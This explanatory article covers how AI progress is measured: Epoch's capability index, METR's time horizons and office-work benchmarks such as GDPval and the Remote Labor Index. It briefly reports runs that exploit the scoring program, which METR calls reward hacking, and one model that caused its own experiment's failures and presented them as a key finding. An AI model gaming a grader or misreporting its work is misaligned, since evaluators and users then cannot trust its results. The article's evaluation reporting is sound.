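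When Epoch AI launched its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so a gain of ten points meant about four times the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

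The conversion is much less reliable for today's models and for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but one this large makes the conversion a poor guide to what a company can delegate.

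Gaps of a point or two predict very little. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 leads with 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, but their 90% intervals run from 159.3 to 165.8 and from 159.0 to 164.9. Even claims about rank alone can depend on gaps this small. Stewart notes that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, far longer than any later model. The lead was certainly long, but it is uncertain when it ended, because Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only 0.3 points and GPT-4's interval is about nine points wide.

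### One general factor

The formula gives each model a single capability number, which assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. Even so, across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability number, together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in models' scores. With a looser cut-off of 25 scores, the figure was 71%. These percentages are probably slightly too high, because the program fitted the formula to the same scores.

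They also cite a principal components analysis that Greg Burnham published at Epoch AI in 2025, using essentially the same data. This technique finds the combination of scores that varies most between models, then the uncorrelated combination that varies next most. Two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general capability that ECI estimates. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues' prediction errors fit that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

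A strong general factor can arise without a single faculty inside the models, because a company with more computing power and better data will tend to improve its models at mathematics, coding and science together. The factor also looks strongest in a sample that runs from weak models of 2023 to the latest ones. Among models with an ECI near 160, general capability can explain little of the difference, and specialities like Claudiness matter more. A company choosing between two leading models is usually comparing models with similar ECIs.

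Safety benchmarks are harder to reduce to one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted similar statistical models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They needed three factors to explain most of the variation: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

The correlations that make an index possible also weaken it. Two mathematics benchmarks may agree because both measure mathematical ability, or because both use the same style of problem and developers train heavily on that style. Epoch's formula treats whatever general capability doesn't explain as separate noise on each benchmark. If these leftovers actually had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 41 benchmarks would carry only as much information as four or five independent ones, and a model's true margin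 of error would be about three times as wide. (The 0.2 is a guess for illustration. The arithmetic is the same as for passages with several questions each.)

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight, just as it does in a plain average. They propose fitting the formula to individual questions, which would make the split irrelevant. They used whole benchmarks because many developers publish only total scores.

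### Which benchmarks get in

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. The formula also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena, which turns people's votes between two models' websites into chess-style ratings. As a result, the index relies less on human judgement and more on answers that a program can mark.

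Designers also tend to build benchmarks that distinguish between the models available at the time. If the leading models cluster around some level of ability, new tests will cluster there too, and the index will be most precise around that level.

Developers can make their models look better by publishing only their best scores or by training with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of selective publishing by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. It has no similar way to correct for training aimed at benchmarks, and accepts that the index overestimates some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this training. If so, those models are further behind closed ones than the index indicates.

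Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, so that people who would have picked different ones can do so. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. These options work well for a buyer who knows what the model is for, but measuring "general capability" still requires someone to decide which benchmarks to include.

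### Has progress sped up?

An index outlasts individual benchmarks, so people use it to study whether AI is improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the following months. It then added the next data point and repeated the test.

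The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

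Epoch AI's updated estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, is that reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year and other models gain 6. At the switch in September 2024, the line for reasoning models is already almost 5 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Epoch is less sure when the change began. Ho and colleagues used a program to find the breakpoint, and the result was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The slope after that date was 1.95 times the slope before it, just short of their threshold of 2. When they ran the program on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time. A break in the index is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

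The ratio of 14 to 6 doesn't depend on Epoch's choice of zero or unit. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0 and GPT-5 to 1 would shrink both slopes by the same factor. But the ratio does depend on the S-shaped formula. Halving every step above 135 and reshaping the curves to match would leave every model's predicted scores unchanged, but progress would then be about 7 points a year instead of 14, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

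Defenders of the index can reply that the logistic curve is a standard choice, not one picked to produce an acceleration. They can also point to the time horizon, which is measured in human time and whose growth also sped up. METR found that the horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a change of 1.75 times. That is useful support, but equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

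Epoch's own main caveat is about subject matter. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can therefore train by trial and reward. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. WeirdML, the measure without any acceleration, involves code too, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. (With only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, a real acceleration could also have gone unnoticed.)

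There is good evidence that the pace of progress changed in 2024 on tasks with checkable answers. "Two to three times as fast" is a fair summary of the charts, but it shouldn't be used in a forecast as a measured speed. The same caution applies to companies' private indices. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's index, AECI, and reports that the cause remains uncertain.

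### Artificial Analysis and METR

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has used a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that the firm selects and weights by hand. Readers can check the arithmetic and object to a particular weight, which is much harder with a statistical fit. But when a new version changes the tests, its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, switched to ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index re-scored only the newest models and so could no longer show progress since 2023.

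A fit like Epoch's can also use the firm's underlying results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does this for 733 model versions, with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o set at zero and one unit equal to one standard deviation among the models with a known price. A typical version has an uncertainty of 0.12 on this scale, which can't be compared with an ECI interval without converting the units.

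In November 2026, METR introduced an index called MCI in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Like ECI, it comes from a statistical model, and METR published it alongside updated time horizons. The update also included tasks that call for judgement, which ECI's benchmarks mostly lack. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and considered none useful.

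## Measuring tasks by the time they take people

A point on a capability index has no meaning outside the index, but METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time people take to do a task. METR gives AI systems tasks that skilled people have also done, and works out how long the tasks can get before a system fails half of them.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why METR measured tasks by length. Models at the time couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, even though it takes little specialist skill. According to METR, AI agents usually have the knowledge for each step, and more often fail at stringing many steps together. On METR's tasks, the time human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

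### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with tasks that a person or an AI can do alone at a computer and that a program can score. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 of these tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some involve looking up a fact or writing one function, and the longest take people up to 30 hours.

Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

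Next, METR measures how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times.

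Suppose three engineers fix a bug in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six. The geometric mean of 1, 2 and 4 is the cube root of 8, so METR would record the task as taking two hours. The ordinary mean is higher, at 2 hours 20 minutes, because the four-hour time has more influence on it. Neither figure includes the fourth engineer's six hours.

To test a model, METR's staff first use a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and text. Some runs score well by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

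Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or logit, which also appeared in the formula for Epoch's index. Epoch estimates difficulty from the AI systems' own scores, while METR uses the human times. A more capable model has a higher a. The slope b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. A program searches for the a and b that make the model's record of successes and failures most probable.

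(METR also limits the influence of similar tasks. It sorts the 228 tasks into 79 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.)

### Reading the 50% and 80% points

Suppose an older version of Larch, the invented model, has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0, so a must equal 0.6 × log₂(120), or about 4.14. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore the t that solves

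1.39 = 4.14 − 0.6 log₂(t)

This gives log₂(t) ≈ 4.6 and t ≈ 24 minutes. A quicker way to get there is to count halvings. Each halving of the task adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so it takes 1.39/0.6, or 2.3 halvings, to get from 50% to 80%. The same curve gives a prediction for every other task length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
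| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. This model should complete about eleven in twelve of the tasks that take people seven or eight minutes, and almost a quarter of those that take eight hours.

Real figures look similar. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's results for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of about 0.56.

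Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it might ask for the 99% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives about 36 seconds for the older Larch. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If faulty scoring rejected every correct answer on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect system would never reach 99%.

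### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because agents write code in one go and look fewer things up.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded at least once in six runs on 98% of the tasks, but it did so on only about two thirds.

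Other AI systems show the same pattern as GPT-5. In their re-analysis of 26 systems, mentioned in the last section, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs on one task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A curve like METR's would predict about 60% if runs were independent. So when an AI agent fails a task, a company will often do better to change the task or the agent before paying for more attempts.

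The people in METR's comparison are also new to the code in each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. A professional who has worked on a project for years would usually be much quicker, so a two-hour task in METR's sense could take the person who would normally do it half an hour. METR therefore warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of an experienced employee's work.

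Most jobs include work that is very unlike METR's tasks. An office worker must talk to other people and decide what is worth doing, often with no program to confirm that the result is right. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks, and in later work they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

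In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year. An exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from those years much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity on a particular date. METR calculates each model's horizon only from its results on the tasks and uses release dates only to draw the chart, so the formula does not force newer models to have longer horizons.

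METR soon needed longer tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty for the newest models and made it easier to see that time horizons had been doubling faster since 2024, about every four months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at the time, 4 hours 50 minutes according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the original paper.

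Within weeks the new suite was too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of over three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

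A rough calculation shows why the interval was so wide. Suppose all 31 of the long tasks took people exactly as long as the model's true horizon. The model should solve half of them, but with so few tasks the standard error of that share is 9 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, a 95% interval then allows the horizon to be more than twice as long or less than half as long as the estimate. This assumes that the human times are exact and that the slope is known, and in reality neither is true. (METR had to correct its own figures in March 2026, after finding a mistake in a setting that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too extreme.)

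Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That was the last model on the old chart. The points stop there because the test had run out of hard tasks, which a reader could mistake for stalled progress. METR also warns that it skips some models, so its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable ones.

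In the next version, released on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year.

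Forecasters had expected shorter horizons. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above 40 hours, about a working week. The comparison is loose because her forecast concerned the older suite, but it was clearly too low.

### Equal doublings and unequal steps

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by replacing log₂(t) with a flexible curve that may bend or level off but never fall:

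ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b f(log₂(t))

The same f converts human time into AI difficulty for all 26 AI systems. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that each take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system.

A flexible curve will always follow the data it is fitted to more closely than a straight line, so they tested it on data they hadn't used for fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results for the fifth, then repeated this for each group. On all 12 of their measures of accuracy, both versions had better average scores than a straight line. Much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

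The reason is that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. On METR's chart, those two systems are nearly two doublings apart, as far apart as systems with horizons of one hour and almost four hours.

This stretch covers a sizeable part of the chart's history. GPT-4 (2023) has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes, and GPT-5 (2025) has one of 137 minutes. That is about five doublings, nearly three of which were between 4 and 30 minutes. Using those years to estimate how much ability goes with a doubling will therefore give too low a figure for the years that followed.

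One of Nguyen and Fithian's results is more favourable to METR's chart. Their second version also gives each AI an ability score, which depends on its results on every task and isn't converted into human time. When they rescaled those scores to fit the axis of METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's points were closer to the ability scores than to Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on software tasks, even if its labels in hours are somewhat inaccurate.

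METR has also questioned the assumptions of its original method, which gives each AI its own slope b. Nguyen and Fithian describe a 2026 research note in which METR tried a single slope for all AIs, which predicted unseen results better on two standard measures. METR also tried a separate flexible curve for each AI, but this brought no improvement, probably because each curve then had too little data.

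The 80% horizon adds information about the trend only if models can have different slopes. With a shared slope of 0.6, every model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so the two must have the same doubling time. METR's published horizons use a separate slope for each model, so the 50% and 80% trends could have diverged, but they were very similar. This is evidence that reliability on shorter tasks has improved along with success on longer ones.

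The shape of the conversion curve is unknown for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight line should continue, and another flat or steep stretch could easily appear. On a flat stretch, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from one week to one month.

### How good are the human times?

Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as given, but those are uncertain too. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models. Long tasks are harder to measure because METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work to time four people on a 30-hour task, and some of those people will fail.

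In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The analysis allowed for tasks with only a few attempts, tasks nobody completed, and the failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

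The doubling time doesn't change if the estimates for all tasks are off by the same factor. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance, so the line through them keeps its slope. An error of that size does affect individual horizons, so Larch's four-hour horizon could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours.

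Failed human attempts are one reason to think that the published horizons are too short. In the earlier example, METR ignored the engineer who gave up on the bug after six hours. That engineer would have needed more than six hours to fix it, if they could fix it at all. Counting the attempt as exactly six hours raises the geometric mean from 2 hours to about 2 hours 38 minutes, so an AI that can do the task gets credit for a longer task. Across METR's data, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

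METR's task times may be too long, at least for a manager who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's time a model could save, because the people timed lacked context that such an employee would have. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say whether it outweighs the opposite one.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it would change the trend as well as the level. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, and the available data can't rule this out. Suppose the recorded time for an 8-minute task is right, but a task recorded as 8 hours would take a typical professional 16. METR's scale has 5.9 doublings between those two tasks, and a correct scale would have 6.9. If the error built up evenly along the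 scale, a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be about 3.4 months. If the bias went the other way, progress would be slower than the chart shows.

Even so, the trend is the most reliable part of METR's chart. On software tasks that a program can mark, the horizon has grown exponentially for years, and neither fitting a different curve nor using different human times removes that growth. The pace is less certain. Treating the human times differently, as ErnestScribbler did, changes the doubling time by about as much as the gap between 4 months and 3.6, so that gap isn't good evidence of a further speed-up. A horizon in hours is less reliable, and it's safest to treat it as correct to within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-4, but not to choose between models with horizons of 10 and 14 hours.

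### Work outside software

A model's time horizon on one kind of work is a poor guide to its horizon on another. METR has estimated horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a four-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of two or three minutes in another kind of work.

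In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, human time had little connection with AI success. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study in which Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

A program can still fit a curve to such data and report a horizon. But if b were 0.1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of half a second. The model's success would depend almost entirely on something other than task length, so the two-hour horizon would be of very little use for predicting which tasks it could do. Before comparing horizons between fields, a reader should therefore check that success falls clearly with human time in each field.

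Even where the time a task takes people is a useful measure, the tasks may not be typical of a job. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on those in METR's original suite.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. METR had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. It also asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff found none of these useful, but METR rated the design work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR.

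Training may explain part of the weakness. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use on questions such as which research direction to pursue, because the right answer may take years to emerge or may never be clear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The same lack of a clear answer makes progress hard to plot. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is an improvement, but nobody can convert it into hours or compare its speed with a doubling every 3.6 months.

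## Judging AI output by the standard of human work

Graders can't use an answer key or unit tests to mark a legal memo or a brochure, so an expert in the field usually has to judge it. Experts tend to use one of three methods. They can compare the AI's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. They can check the work against a list of requirements, called a rubric, and give partial credit. Or they can decide whether they would accept the work from an employee or paid contractor. The same work can do well under one method and fail under another.

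### A spreadsheet that earns 65%

Suppose a bakery owner asks Larch, the invented model, for a spreadsheet and a two-page memo on whether to open a second shop. The rent is £4,000 a month, but Larch enters £4,000 for the whole year, so the spreadsheet understates costs by £44,000. Larch forecasts a yearly profit of £30,000 and recommends signing the lease in the memo. With the correct rent, the forecast would be a yearly loss of £14,000.

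An accountant marks the work against a rubric with 20 points:

| Requirement | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every type of cost and income | 5 | 5 |
| Formulas work | 3 | 3 |
| Clear layout and charts | 3 | 3 |
| Clear writing | 2 | 2 |
| Correct rent, total costs and profit | 3 | 0 |
| Correct break-even point and bad-year forecast | 2 | 0 |
| Sound recommendation, with figures to support it | 2 | 0 |

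Larch earns 13 points, or 65%, for a memo that would lose the owner money. All seven missing points come from one wrong cell. Correcting it takes seconds, but the owner would have to check the whole spreadsheet to find it. A draft that got every number right but lost seven points for its layout, writing and clumsy formulas would also earn 65%, and the owner could use it after half an hour of tidying up. The rubric's designer could reduce this problem by giving no points to any memo with a wrong recommendation, which would make the rubric more like an acceptance test.

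In a blind comparison, Larch's result depends on whose work it is compared with. If an accountant has written a correct but plain report, a judge who checks the rent will choose the accountant's, while one who only reads the reports may well choose Larch's. If the accountant made the same mistake as Larch, Larch could win with a report that nobody should use. A preference also doesn't show how much better one report is than the other. A model could win nine comparisons out of ten by a little and lose the tenth because its advice would ruin the client.

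If asked only whether to accept the report, the owner would reject it. Buyers care most about this verdict, but it discards a lot of information because a near miss and an empty file both count as failures. Experts accept 45 out of 100 of Larch's reports, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 55 need five minutes of correction or are worthless. People's first drafts are often sent back for changes too.

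### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval uses blind comparison. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. They built the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, counts 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. Each task comes with background information and reference files, as a real assignment might.

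Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at the launch in September 2025. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that in blind tests on 220 tasks, judges rated Claude's work as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time, and that GPT-5 was a close second. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a score of 50% on this measure falls slightly short of parity. If judges called 10% of comparisons a tie, a model at 50% would win 40% and lose 50%. At 70.9%, the model wins more often than it loses as long as ties make up less than about 40% of comparisons. But the professional's work was still better on 29% of tasks, and the percentage doesn't show by how much.

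Results also vary by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide decks and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text. Attractive formatting might sway judges, and plain text has none. But the plain-text tasks were also different from the others and may have been harder for the models, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

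Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks, in which models compete with each other. It reports Elo ratings, the chess-style scale, on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which means it should win about 70% of their comparisons. In Artificial Analysis' newer *GDPval-AA v2.1* table, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by only ten points, 1866 to 1856. That gives it an expected win rate of 51%, so the two models perform almost equally on these tasks. Ratings based on comparisons between models can't show how often a professional would have done better than both.

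In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval is wrong to select fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible choice for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's occupations are better for estimating how much ordinary office work AI could affect.

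### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is closer to an acceptance test. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Their combined price is $144,000, or $600 each. An AI agent has to complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its files with those a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

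The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes this standard as the quality a paying client would accept, but the two aren't quite the same. A client might accept something slightly worse than a professional's work if it cost a few dollars and arrived in an hour, so the automation rate may understate how much AI work people would be willing to buy.

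When the RLI launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Tech Brew (2025) lists corrupt or empty files, missing parts, and shoddy or inconsistent work as typical failures. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder names Claude Fable 5 as the leader, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The previous record was 4.17%. The newer models also had better scaffolding, so the rise from 2.5% isn't due to the models alone.

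A rate this close to zero hides most of the differences between weak systems. The RLI therefore also has an Elo scale, described in United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, which fixes the human professionals' work at 1,000. An agent can score higher than its predecessor on this scale by producing better work, even if evaluators would reject the work of both.

### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his regular work to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger version that followed in October, the Epoch Automation Reports.

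Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Stewart explains that each model received roughly the context a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch's staff marked the results with rubrics based on what they expect of each other. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

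Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% on the rubric. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have earned their points on the easier items.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is much like the bakery rent example. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too crowded to get its message across. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

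In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six newer models she tested also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. They included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

This result supports only limited conclusions. Eleven tasks from one unusual organisation are a very small sample of office work. "Rejected or revised" covers everything from a useless draft to one that an editor could quickly fix. The models also couldn't ask questions or respond to feedback, as employees normally can.

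The choice of tasks matters even more. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the suite because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, "no model meets the standard" could stay true for years while AI takes over more of Epoch's work. The number of removed tasks would be worth publishing next to the average score.

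### Why the results differ so much

| Suite | What counts as success | Leading result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | as good as or better than a professional's work, judged blind | 70.9% of tasks (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | at least as good as a paid freelancer's work | 16.1% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | meets every requirement for an employee's work | none reliably; 65% of the rubric on average (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

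The oldest and weakest model in the table has the best-looking result, so the models can't be the reason for the difference. GPT-5's results also vary widely between benchmarks. In September 2025 it was a close second on GDPval to a system that matched or beat experts on nearly half the tasks, but a month later its automation rate on the RLI was 1.7%.

Some of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. Most GDPval tasks call for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce well. An RLI project may require a 3D model or an edited video, so the agent has to operate specialised software and check the results by eye or ear. Epoch's tasks call for ordinary documents and charts, but much of the difficulty is in working out what Epoch would want.

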